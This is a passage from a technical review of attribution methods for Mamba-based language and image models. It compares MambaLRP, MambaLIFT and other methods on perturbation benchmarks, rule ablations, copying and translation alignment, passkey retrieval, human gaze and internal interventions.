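|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | VMamba-T | 0.22 to 0.35 | Superior | 1.54 to 1.70 |
| Mean colour | VMamba-B | 0.03 to 0.16 | Superior | 1.05 to 1.20 |
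| Blur | VMamba-T | 0.00 to 0.12 | Non-inferior | 1.18 to 1.34 |
| Blur | VMamba-B | −0.03 to 0.09 | Equivalent | 0.95 to 1.09 |

"Superior" means the 95 per cent interval excludes zero and a separate test based on the ranks of the differences is also significant. "Non-inferior" means the interval lies above −0.10, so MambaLIFT is at most slightly worse. "Equivalent" means the 90 per cent interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

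On VMamba-T with blurring, the interval starts just above zero, at 0.0025, but MambaLIFT does not count as superior, so the rank-based test must have fallen short of significance. The methods do not count as equivalent either, because the 90 per cent interval extends to 0.109. The data do not show whether MambaLIFT has a small lead in this setting or none.

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP on VMamba-B is statistically significant with mean-colour replacement, but at 0.09 it is below the 0.10 margin that Kakati and Puhan use for equivalence. It also comes from only one of the two orders of removal. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, MambaLIFT lowers the average output to 3.85, compared with 4.00 for MambaLRP. When the least relevant are removed first, MambaLRP keeps the output slightly higher, at 7.72 compared with 7.66, so it would have ranked first in a study using only this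 order.

MambaLIFT's advantage also depends on its own reference. On the images used for choosing settings, its best score was 4.10 with noise references, 3.83 with the mean colour and 3.74 with blur. MambaLRP's best score was 3.85, so MambaLIFT was ahead only with noise. Kakati and Puhan chose among 15 combinations of settings for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP. Having more settings to choose from is still an advantage for MambaLIFT, even though testing on separate images prevents the scores from benefiting directly from the selection.

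### Agreement between the benchmarks

MambaLRP scores higher than Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LRP-LN on every model in both studies. This holds for language and image models, for two image architectures and, in the 2026 study, for two Integrated Gradients references. LRP-LN always scores higher than Gradient×Input, which ranks pixels about as well as chance on all three image models.

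The order of the remaining methods differs between Vim-S and VMamba. On Vim-S, SmoothGrad scores below Integrated Gradients and far below LRP-LN. On both VMamba models, it scores above LRP-LN and Integrated Gradients with a mean-colour reference, although the two studies used the same number of noisy copies and the same amount of noise. The difference could come from the architecture or from the 2026 study's ranking by absolute value, which would hide any reversed signs. Neither benchmark tested the attention-style methods on VMamba, so they don't show whether those methods' good results on Vim-S extend to it.

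MambaLRP's lead over Integrated Gradients on VMamba-T depends partly on using the γ-rule in the convolutions. Without it, MambaLRP scored 1.89 on the images used for choosing settings, below the 2.52 of Integrated Gradients with noise references. It still scored far higher than Gradient×Input, but the conservation rules alone would not have put it ahead of every gradient method.

In each benchmark, the winning method came from the group that ran the comparison. That group chose the test and implemented the competing methods, which gave it many opportunities to favour its own method unintentionally. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions of the attention-style methods for the language models because no code was available, and Kakati and Puhan had to adapt MambaLRP to VMamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference. Kakati and Puhan's preprint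 has not yet been peer reviewed, but they reduced the opportunities for bias by specifying the main test in advance and evaluating on separate images.

MambaLRP's results in the 2026 benchmark are more convincing than its first place in the 2024 one because Kakati and Puhan, who ran the 2026 tests, had no reason to favor it. It scored at least 1.0 higher than every gradient method they tested. No independent group has reported a comparable result for MambaLIFT.

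## What each rule contributes to the perturbation score

MambaLRP comes closer to conservation than the gradient methods and scores higher on the perturbation test, but better conservation may not explain the higher score. MambaLRP's rules also change which paths the gradient follows and how noisy the gradient is, and either change could improve the ranking even without better conservation. Removing or replacing one rule at a time helps separate these explanations.

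### Removing one rule at a time

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out the SiLU, gate and scan rules in turn and repeated the perturbation test, using the smallest language model on SST-2 film reviews and Vim-S on ImageNet.

| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | Loss | ImageNet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.978 | | 4.715 | |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 2% | 4.618 | 2% |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 13% | 4.022 | 15% |
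| Without the scan rule | 0.577 | 71% | 0.144 | 97% |

Each omission breaks conservation, but the losses differ enormously. The calculus of the three failures suggests why.

At the SiLU, the errors are modest for positive inputs, and signs reverse only where the output is small. A token's relevance is a sum over many channels. If the errors inflate every token's sum by a similar factor, the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

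The doubling at the output gate distorts the total relevance more, but it does not change the order of the inputs within a single gated branch. It only shifts the balance between that branch and the residual path, which is consistent with the loss of 13 to 15 per cent.

In the scan, the error differs from token to token and can reverse the sign of distant tokens' relevance, which changes how the tokens are ranked. Without the scan rule, the Vim-S map ranks pixels little better than chance.

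It is less clear why the image model loses more than the language model. One possible reason comes from the forward-pass experiments on MambaVision, an image classifier that lost little accuracy when its selection parameters no longer depended on the input. If Vim-S also relies little on selection, the gradient through those parameters would add mostly error to its map. In a language model, the same gradient would add some information along with the error.

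LRP-LN, which has none of the three rules, scored 0.877 on SST-2 and 2.548 on Vim-S, well above MambaLRP without the scan rule, which still has the SiLU and gate rules. Adding those two rules without the scan rule therefore seems to make the ranking worse.

That is hard to explain, because the half rule should help here by reducing the weight of the faulty branch relative to the residual path. The SiLU rule might remove an error that had partly offset the scan's error, or the two implementations might differ in some other way. For example, on Vim-S, LRP-LN uses the basic rule in the convolutions, while the removal study presumably kept the γ-rule there.

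How much each rule contributes depends on which others are in place, so the losses in the table are not separate shares of MambaLRP's advantage. On SST-2 they add up to 1.69, but the complete method leads LRP-LN by only 1.10. The study did not test any single rule by itself, including the scan rule.

### Two gate rules that both conserve relevance

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared the half rule with freezing the gate branch, which sends all the relevance to the scan's output. The table also includes the removal study's scores without any gate rule.

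| Treatment of the gate | Conserves relevance | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | Yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No rule | No | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Frozen gate branch | Yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Freezing the gate branch scores 20 per cent lower than the half rule on SST-2 and 24 per cent lower on ImageNet. Both methods conserve relevance at the gate, so conservation cannot explain the difference. Freezing also scores 8 to 11 per cent lower than leaving the doubling uncorrected, so in this case a backward pass that violates conservation ranks the inputs better than one that satisfies it.

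The direction of the gradient probably matters more than its length. Leaving the doubling uncorrected keeps the proportions between the scan and the gate, whereas freezing the gate removes one of the two routes, so tokens receive no relevance for opening or closing the gate.

Suppose a gated branch outputs 6. Two-thirds of the scan's output comes from token 1 and one-third from token 2, while the gate depends on token 2 alone. Removing token 1 lowers the branch's output by 4. Removing token 2 closes the gate and lowers the branch's output by 6. In the last two columns, token 1 also adds 3 to the output through the residual path.

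| | Token 1, branch only | Token 2, branch only | Token 1, with residual | Token 2, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Half rule | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No rule | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Frozen gate branch | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

With the branch alone, doubling the relevances puts the tokens in the right order, but freezing the gate does not. Once the residual path contributes, doubling gives token 2 too much weight and reverses the order. Only the half rule orders the tokens correctly in both cases. Freezing would be the better choice if the gate stayed open regardless of token 2, so judging by the scores, the gates in these two models seem to respond to the input in ways that affect the prediction.

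Arras and colleagues found the opposite in their LSTM experiments, where the half rule did barely better than random on film reviews. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* likewise cites an earlier suggestion that LRP works poorly in LSTMs if gates take part in the backward pass. All of these gate rules conserve relevance, so conservation cannot explain either result.

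The choice of rule hardly matters in some networks. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to models of gene activity in cells. In one of these models, STATE, freezing the attention weights instead of using AttnLRP's attention rules gave nearly the same gene rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing relevance.

### The γ-rule on Vim-S

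The γ-rule, like the basic rule, conserves relevance for any γ, but it also damps contributions that nearly cancel. Any improvement from it therefore reflects reduced noise rather than better conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried it with γ = 0.25 on every combination of the input projection, convolution and output projection in the Vim-S blocks.

| Projections with the γ-rule | Basic rule in the convolution | γ-rule in the convolution |
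|---|---|---|
| None | 4.684 | 4.715 |
| Input | 4.599 | 4.597 |
| Output | 4.336 | 4.283 |
| Both | 4.218 | 4.196 |

The best combination, and the one adopted, uses the γ-rule only in the convolution. It improves on the basic rule by 0.031, or 0.7 per cent. In the other three rows, using the γ-rule in the convolution slightly lowers the score. Using it in the output projection always lowers the score, by 7 to 9 per cent, perhaps because the contributions it damps there are real evidence.

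Noise suppression by the γ-rule therefore explains almost none of MambaLRP's lead on Vim-S. With the basic rule in all three layers, the method would still score 75 per cent higher than the best competitor, MambaAttr. The γ-rule does not affect the language results, because the language models use the basic rule throughout.

### The γ-rule on VMamba

The results differ on VMamba-T. Kakati and Puhan tested five values of γ with mean-colour replacement on their calibration images, the set they used to choose settings.

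| γ | MambaLRP | MambaLIFT, mean colour | MambaLIFT, blur | MambaLIFT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| 0.15 | 3.79 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.71 | 4.07 |
| 0.30 | 3.84 | 3.83 | 3.66 | 4.07 |
| 0.35 | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 4.07 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.25 doubles MambaLRP's score, though the exact value makes little difference above 0.15. Without the γ-rule, MambaLRP scores lower than Integrated Gradients with noise references, which gets 2.52 on the same images.

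MambaLIFT provides a cleaner test of conservation than MambaLRP. MambaLRP loses relevance to biases on VMamba, and changing γ could alter how much it loses. MambaLIFT's relevances sum to the output difference for every γ in the table, so changing γ only changes how that total is divided. Its best score with each reference is still 35 to 87 per cent higher than its score at γ = 0.

Integrated Gradients also accounts for the whole output difference, apart from a small error from averaging over 30 steps. It scores 0.32 with a mean-colour reference, while MambaLIFT scores 4.10 with noise references. The scores of methods that account for their full target therefore span nearly the whole range on VMamba-T.

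The γ-rule also accounts for most of MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients when both use noise references. The lead is 1.58 at γ = 0.15 and 0.27 at γ = 0. Integrated Gradients used ordinary gradients without a γ-rule, so the comparison reflects differences in both noise suppression and how the methods treat the scan.

### Conservation and noise suppression

Comparing LRP-LN with MambaLRP, with and without the γ-rule, shows how much the architecture matters. For VMamba-T, the LRP-LN score comes from the evaluation images and the two MambaLRP scores come from the calibration images. The two sets seem comparable, since the final MambaLRP scores 3.88 on one and 3.85 on the other.

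| Method | Vim-S | VMamba-T |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-LN | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| MambaLRP, basic rule in convolutions | 4.68 | 1.89 |
| MambaLRP, γ-rule in convolutions | 4.72 | 3.85 |

On Vim-S, the rules for the SiLU, scan and gate account for nearly all of the improvement over LRP-LN. On VMamba-T, which has no output gate, the corresponding rules account for about a third of the improvement and the γ-rule for two-thirds. These shares are calculated by adding the γ-rule last. Adding it to LRP-LN first might improve that baseline considerably, which would change the conserving rules' share. Neither study reports LRP-LN with the γ-rule.

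Differences between the models' convolutions may explain part of the contrast. In a Vim-S block, the convolution combines a few neighbouring positions within one channel, so few contributions can cancel. VMamba also has convolutions between its stages and in its stem, the layers that turn pixels into features, and these combine many channels as well as positions. Kakati and Puhan use one γ for all of MambaLIFT's two-dimensional convolutions, so the rule also applies where relevance reaches the pixels.

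*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which proposes a version of LRP for arbitrary architectures, links noise under the basic rule to the stabilising term, which can dominate a small denominator. This cannot be the main cause of noise in MambaLIFT, because its basic rule for a convolution multiplies by the weights without dividing. Its noise more likely comes from large contributions of opposite sign and rapidly changing gradients.

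Some of the γ-rule's gain may come just from its maps being smoother. Blurring the other methods' maps before ranking the pixels would be a simple way to check this. Kakati and Puhan blurred all maps slightly for display, with a filter width of 4 pixels, but ranked the pixels from the unblurred maps.

Some evidence still suggests that correcting the scan helps for reasons other than noise. The scan rule is decisive on SST-2, where no γ-rule is involved, but it could help there just by cutting off the gradient through the selection parameters, which may be noisy. MambaLIFT keeps that gradient path and changes the multipliers along it so that the total is correct. With a mean-colour reference, which matches MambaLRP's implicit one, MambaLIFT's best score on VMamba-T is 3.83 and MambaLRP's is 3.85. A method can therefore score well on that model without cutting off the path, although Kakati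 and Puhan did not test keeping the path without correcting it.

A more direct experiment would compare several conserving treatments of the scan. Kakati and Puhan already have such variants but report no perturbation scores for them. If the scores differed widely, how relevance is divided would matter more than whether it is conserved. One could also rescale the uncorrected relevance at each scan to restore its total without changing how the tokens rank there. If that recovered little of the lost score, the correct total alone would not explain why the scan rule works.

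### Small differences and tuned settings

The 2024 tables on rule removal, the gate and the γ-rule have no error bars, which hardly affects the result for the scan rule but makes the smallest differences uncertain. In the 2026 benchmark, which used 1,000 images, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between MambaLIFT and MambaLRP extended about 0.06 to either side. The γ-rule's gain of 0.031 on Vim-S is about half that, and the SiLU rule's gain of 0.097 is only somewhat larger. The intervals for these gains could be narrower, because two versions of one method produce more similar maps than two different methods do, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report the figures needed to calculate them.

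They also chose where to apply the γ-rule with the same perturbation test that they used to compare methods, whereas for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients they used settings suggested in the original papers. The winning score of 4.715 appears in both the search and the main benchmark, so both apparently used the same images. Any resulting advantage is small, because applying the basic rule throughout already scores 4.684.

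Kakati and Puhan tuned on separate images, but their procedure still favours settings that suit mean-colour replacement. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* also tunes on its evaluation metric. It selects the combination of LRP rules for each architecture using the same faithfulness evaluation on which LRP then outperforms the other methods.

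## Tests against known answers, human gaze and internal interventions

MambaLRP outscores the gradient methods in both perturbation benchmarks, but those benchmarks remove parts of the input, and a model can respond unpredictably to what is left. Other tests leave the input intact. Some compare an attribution map with a known answer or with where people look. Others change a quantity inside the model and compare the effect with that quantity's relevance. Relevance does much worse in some of these tests.

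### Copying a sequence

Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models, with 13 million parameters and eight layers, to read a string of 50 tokens and then repeat it. To produce the tenth token of the copy, a model has to retrieve the tenth token of the source, so a good explanation of each copied token should point to its source.

In a grid with copied tokens as rows and source tokens as columns, the correct cells lie on a diagonal. Pitorro and Treviso also counted the cells directly beside the diagonal as correct, because the trained models focused slightly off it. They compared each method's scores with this grid using AUC, average precision and recall at K. AUC is the probability that a random correct cell ranks above a random incorrect one, so a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. Average precision is higher when correct cells rank near the top, and recall at K is the share of correct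 cells found among the K highest-ranked.

| Method | AUC | Recall at K | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Mamba-Attention and Mamba-Attribution are attention-style methods. The three versions of LATIM differ in how they score the vector that each token adds to a layer's output. The simplest uses the vector's length as the score. ALTI measures how much closer a token's vector brings the sum of the vectors to the full output, and ALTI-Logit measures how much the token adds to the logit of the predicted token.

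MambaLRP has a worse AUC than a random ranking, but not a worse average precision or recall. If the grid has 50 × 50 cells, then 148 are correct and a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.06. MambaLRP reaches 0.22, and its recall lies between those of the two attention-style methods. It therefore seems to rank some correct cells at the very top and many others near the bottom.

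Strongly negative relevance would produce this pattern. If 3 of 20 cells are correct and have relevances of 5, −3 and −4, while the others lie between −1 and 1, the AUC is only 0.33, although the average precision of 0.42 is far above the 0.15 expected by chance. Ranking by absolute value would raise the AUC to 1.

Pitorro and Treviso do not say how they combined MambaLRP's signed relevances or whether they kept the signs. But signs may not be the whole explanation, because ALTI-Logit also gives signed scores and has an AUC of 0.85.

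### Why the result differs from the perturbation rankings

MambaLRP treats the selection parameters as constants, so tokens receive no relevance for setting them, even though copying depends on them. This may contribute to MambaLRP's low AUC but cannot explain it alone, because LATIM has the same limitation and the highest scores in the table. LATIM multiplies each token's value by the actual scan coefficients and gate value, so a token receives no relevance for influencing either.

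The methods also measure different things. Pitorro and Treviso took the maps for this task from layer 4, where the Mamba model had learned to copy. It was also the only layer they had specially initialised to help with recall. A map of this layer shows which positions the layer reads from. MambaLRP instead traces the final output back through all eight layers to the original tokens.

Those tokens can include ones outside the three diagonals. Each layer's convolution mixes neighbouring positions, so the vector at one position may contain information about several earlier tokens. A model could use that information to find its place in the string. A method that covers the whole network would then correctly give those earlier tokens some relevance, but the test would count that relevance as an error.

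The choice of output to explain could also matter, because a model can favour the correct one of the 32 symbols either by raising its logit or by lowering the other 31. If a source token mainly lowers the others, its relevance for the correct symbol's logit could be small or negative even though the copy depends on it. A perturbation test that tracks only that logit would also miss the token's effect on the others.

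An implementation mistake is also possible. Pitorro and Treviso ran MambaLRP themselves on models they had trained, and their own method won the comparison. The 2024 perturbation benchmark has the same weakness, since MambaLRP's developers ran it and their method won.

One could separate these explanations by replacing each source token in the copying models' input with a different symbol and recording how the logits of the copied tokens change. The resulting grid would show which tokens the model depends on, including any beside the diagonal, and every method could be compared with it. Pitorro and Treviso report no such experiment.

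### Word alignment in translation

MambaLRP does considerably better on a second test from the same study. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models to translate into English and checked whether the relevance of each translated word pointed to the corresponding word in the original. They measured this with the alignment error rate, which is 0 when the word links match the reference perfectly.

The reference alignments were manual for a set of German–English sentences and came from an automatic tool, AwesomeAlign, for the German and French sentences from the translation dataset IWSLT17. The table gives the error rates for the original Mamba architecture with 130 and 370 million parameters.

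| Method | Manual, German: 130M | 370M | Automatic, German: 130M | 370M | Automatic, French: 130M | 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
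| LATIM, ALTI | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

MambaLRP has a lower error rate than both attention-style methods and ALTI-Logit in every column. The simplest version of LATIM is always better than MambaLRP, but only by 0.03 or 0.04 on the manual alignments.

The comparison favours the last four methods in the table because their figures come from each method's best layer, whereas MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit combine all layers. Finding the best layer requires a reference alignment, which a user explaining a new translation does not have.

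Even a perfect attribution method might not reach an error rate of zero. Reference alignments record which words translate each other, but a model may also use other words. For example, it may use a verb later in the sentence to translate an ambiguous noun. A faithful map would give that verb some relevance, and the test would penalise the map for it.

The translation results make it less likely that MambaLRP generally fails to locate sources. They suggest that the cause is particular to the copying experiment, such as the treatment of signs or the tiny models, but they do not show which.

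LATIM also provides evidence on whether the decomposition must be exact. The SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs of its parts, so LATIM's vectors do not add up exactly to a layer's output. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the average error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. Pitorro and Treviso then trained a version without the SiLU, which reduced this error to zero. The alignment error rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.46, and training the original model further, with its SiLU, also gave 0.46.

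### Finding a passkey in a long text

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP on the needle-in-a-haystack retrieval test. They hid a passkey at one of eleven depths in a text made of repeated filler sentences, such as "The grass is green", and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model to complete the phrase "The passkey is". The texts were 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long, and the longest matched the context length used in fine-tuning.

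The usual score for this test is how often the model gives the right passkey. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added a second score, explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which measures whether the most relevant tokens are at the passkey's position. They used the top two tokens because the most relevant one was usually the token just before the generated one, and the evidence for the passkey came second. By this score, the model generally relied on the hidden passkey.

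In one example, however, the passkey was 6300 and the text also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model correctly produced 300, the second part of the passkey, but MambaLRP gave high relevance to the 300 in the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues concluded that the model had based its correct answer on the wrong passage, which retrieval accuracy would not reveal.

This conclusion assumes that the map is right, but the result would look the same if MambaLRP had assigned the relevance to the wrong passage. Changing the room number to 6411 would help check this. If the model then failed to produce 300, its answer must have depended on the room number. If it still produced 300, the passkey sentence was sufficient, although the model might have used both passages in the original text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report this check.

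In the simple version of the test, the passkey appears only in the hidden passage. A model that outputs it correctly must have taken it from there, so high relevance on that passage is some evidence for the method. The evidence is weak because the study did not run other attribution methods for comparison, and a simple search for numbers would also find the passkey among sentences about grass and snow. The test also examines only the two most relevant tokens, whereas an AUC reflects the whole ranking, so MambaLRP can pass the test and still have a low AUC on the copying task.

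### Long contexts and other uses

In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, tokens with high relevance appeared throughout passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Transformers Llama-2 and Llama-3, using the LRP method of Ali and colleagues.

Llama-2 had the most evenly spread relevance of the three models and the largest share on distant tokens. However, it was trained on contexts of only 4,096 tokens and wrote nonsense on longer passages, repeating a single Cyrillic letter at about 8,000 tokens. Most of its relevant tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text, had no meaning of their own. Relevance on distant tokens is therefore not enough to show that a model uses distant information well.

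Llama-3 and Mamba both gave more relevance to tokens near the end, though Llama-3 gave more than Mamba to tokens at intermediate distances. Its relevant tokens were also more meaningful. Llama-3 has 8 billion parameters and Mamba has 130 million, so the difference cannot be attributed to the architecture.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to look for gender bias in models that classify people's occupations from short biographies. They counted how often gendered words were among the five most relevant tokens. For nurses, the rate was 5.8 per cent with the 130-million-parameter Mamba model and 4.2 per cent with the 1.4-billion-parameter one, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-2. MambaLRP also highlighted a Chinese watermark on an image, which they took as a sign that the image classifier relied on it.

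These findings are plausible, and detecting such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use attribution. But they are not evidence that the method is faithful, because each was reached by assuming that it is. An independent check would be to change "she" to "he" in the biographies or erase the watermark, then see whether the prediction changes.

### Comparison with human gaze

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps with eye-tracking recordings. They trained three image classifiers without the recordings and explained each with methods designed for its architecture. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they used three methods that weight the feature maps of the last convolutional stage. For ViT-Base, a Transformer, they used a method that combines attention with relevance. For ViM-Base, a Vision Mamba model, they used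 MambaLRP.

The recordings came from three very different viewing tasks:

- Twenty-five people without expert knowledge of birds compared photographs of two species, then had three seconds to classify another photograph.
- One radiologist examined 1,083 chest X-rays, which were normal or showed pneumonia or heart failure.
- Twenty people looked freely at 120 photographs of happy, sad and neutral faces.

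Stefani and colleagues set negative relevance to zero, because a gaze map has no counterpart to evidence against a class, and then rescaled each map so that its values summed to 1. They compared each pair of maps using Jensen–Shannon similarity and chi-square similarity, which are both 1 for identical maps, and the ordinary correlation between pixel values.

MambaLRP agreed poorly with gaze on natural images. On the X-rays, the two similarity scores were close to their maximum, but the correlation was near zero.

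This combination can arise when both maps are nearly flat. For example, the model's map might give four regions of an image the values 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, while the gaze map gives them 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. Both similarity scores are above 0.99 because each region has almost the same value in the two maps. The correlation is exactly zero because the small differences between regions in one map are unrelated to those in the other. The high similarity does not show that the model and the radiologist focused on the same parts of the X-ray.

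The X-ray result also changed between the training and test images. The two similarity scores shifted by 0.083 and 0.140, more than their standard deviations across images, while the scores for the other models and methods were stable. Stefani and colleagues suspect that numerical problems in the relevance rule caused the shift, rather than overfitting by the classifier.

They describe MambaLRP as treating the gate as a constant and sending all the relevance through the scan, whereas the original 2024 method gives half to each branch. If their code follows this description, they tested the variant that scored 20 to 24 per cent lower in the 2024 perturbation tests.

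### Why human agreement is not faithfulness

An attribution map is supposed to show what a model uses, which may not be what a person would look at. If a classifier recognises a bird species by the branches the bird usually sits on, a faithful map highlights the branches. A map that highlights the bird's head would match human gaze better, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the branches.

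ViM-Base's similarity scores were highest on X-rays, the domain where it was least accurate. It classified 63.6 per cent of the test X-rays correctly, compared with 78.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 81.3 per cent for ViT-Base. Its accuracy was 84.3 per cent on birds and 97.2 per cent on faces.

The Transformer showed a similar pattern. Keeping most of its pretrained weights fixed during training lowered its accuracy on the X-rays from 81.3 to 73.8 per cent but raised its Jensen–Shannon similarity with the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65. Stefani and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and accuracy do not necessarily rise together. They also state that a closer resemblance to human behaviour does not make a model and its explanation method better.

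The study also does not show which architecture best matches human gaze, because each has its own attribution methods. A difference between ViM-Base and ResNet-50 could come from the network, the method or both. On the X-rays, changing only the method changed the standard deviation of the chi-square similarity of ResNet-50's maps from about 0.36 to 0.07.

The methods for ResNet-50 also produce only a 14 × 14 grid of values, which is then enlarged into a smooth map, whereas MambaLRP can assign separate relevance to every pixel. Gaze maps are smooth because researchers blur the points where a person's eyes rested. A smooth attribution map might therefore match them better even if it were no more accurate about the model. Applying several methods to the same Vision Mamba network, with equal smoothing, would separate the effect of the method from that of the architecture.

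### Resetting a mechanism inside the model

An intervention inside the network requires no human judgement about what the model should use. Kakati and Puhan intervened on the mechanisms in VMamba-T to which MambaLIFT assigns relevance. They reset one mechanism in one block to its value for the reference image, left the other computations unchanged, and measured how far the class score fell. If relevance predicted the effect of this change, resetting mechanisms with more relevance would lower the score more.

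The table gives the rank correlation between a mechanism's relevance and the fall in the score, for three kinds of reference image.

| Mechanism | Noise | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content through the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Content through the skip path | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection parameters together | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Step size alone | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Input projection alone | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
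| Readout alone | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scan module | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The relevance of the content weakly predicts the effect. The joint relevance of the selection parameters, which MambaLIFT was designed to include, and the relevance of memory predict almost nothing.

Kakati and Puhan also switched off memory in all blocks at once, which stopped differences from the reference carrying over from one scan step to the next. Memory had a positive share of the relevance with every reference, but switching it off raised the class score by 29 per cent of the output difference with noise and by 25 per cent with the mean colour. The score fell only with the blurred reference, by 15 per cent, far less than memory's 56 per cent share.

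Part of the disagreement comes from multiplication. In an earlier example, *a* rose from 2 to 5 and *b* from 1 to 3, so their product rose by 13. MambaLIFT assigns 6 of this to *a* and 7 to *b*. Resetting *a* alone lowers the product by 9, and resetting *b* alone lowers it by 10. These effects sum to 19 rather than 13 because each includes the whole interaction between the two changes, whereas the relevances divide it. In VMamba-T, the effect of resetting the whole scan module likewise differed from the sum of the effects of resetting its content, skip path and selection parameters separately, by 0.54 to 0.93 in units of the class score.

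For very small changes, the interaction becomes negligible. If *a* rises only from 2 to 2.003 and *b* from 1 to 1.002, the relevance of *a* and the effect of resetting it differ by about 0.1 per cent. Kakati and Puhan found that relevance and effect in the network likewise differed by at most 0.14 per cent when the reference was almost identical to the image. This suggests that the implementation is correct and that the disagreement arises from large changes.

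However, they used the basic rule in the convolutions for this check and the γ-rule for the interventions in the table. The γ-rule, by design, moves relevance away from the actual contributions, so it could account for some of the weak correlations. Repeating the larger interventions with the basic rule would show how much.

The interventions are not a perfect standard either. Resetting the memory to its value for a noise image while the rest of the network processes a photograph creates combinations that did not occur in training. Smaller and more natural changes may be easier to predict. Relevance patching, the LRP-based approximation described earlier, closely matched activation patching for some components of GPT-2 Large, but the replacement activations in that test came from another prompt for the same task.

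MambaLIFT had the highest perturbation score of the methods tested on VMamba-T, so a method can rank pixels well and still give mechanism shares that do not predict the effect of an intervention.
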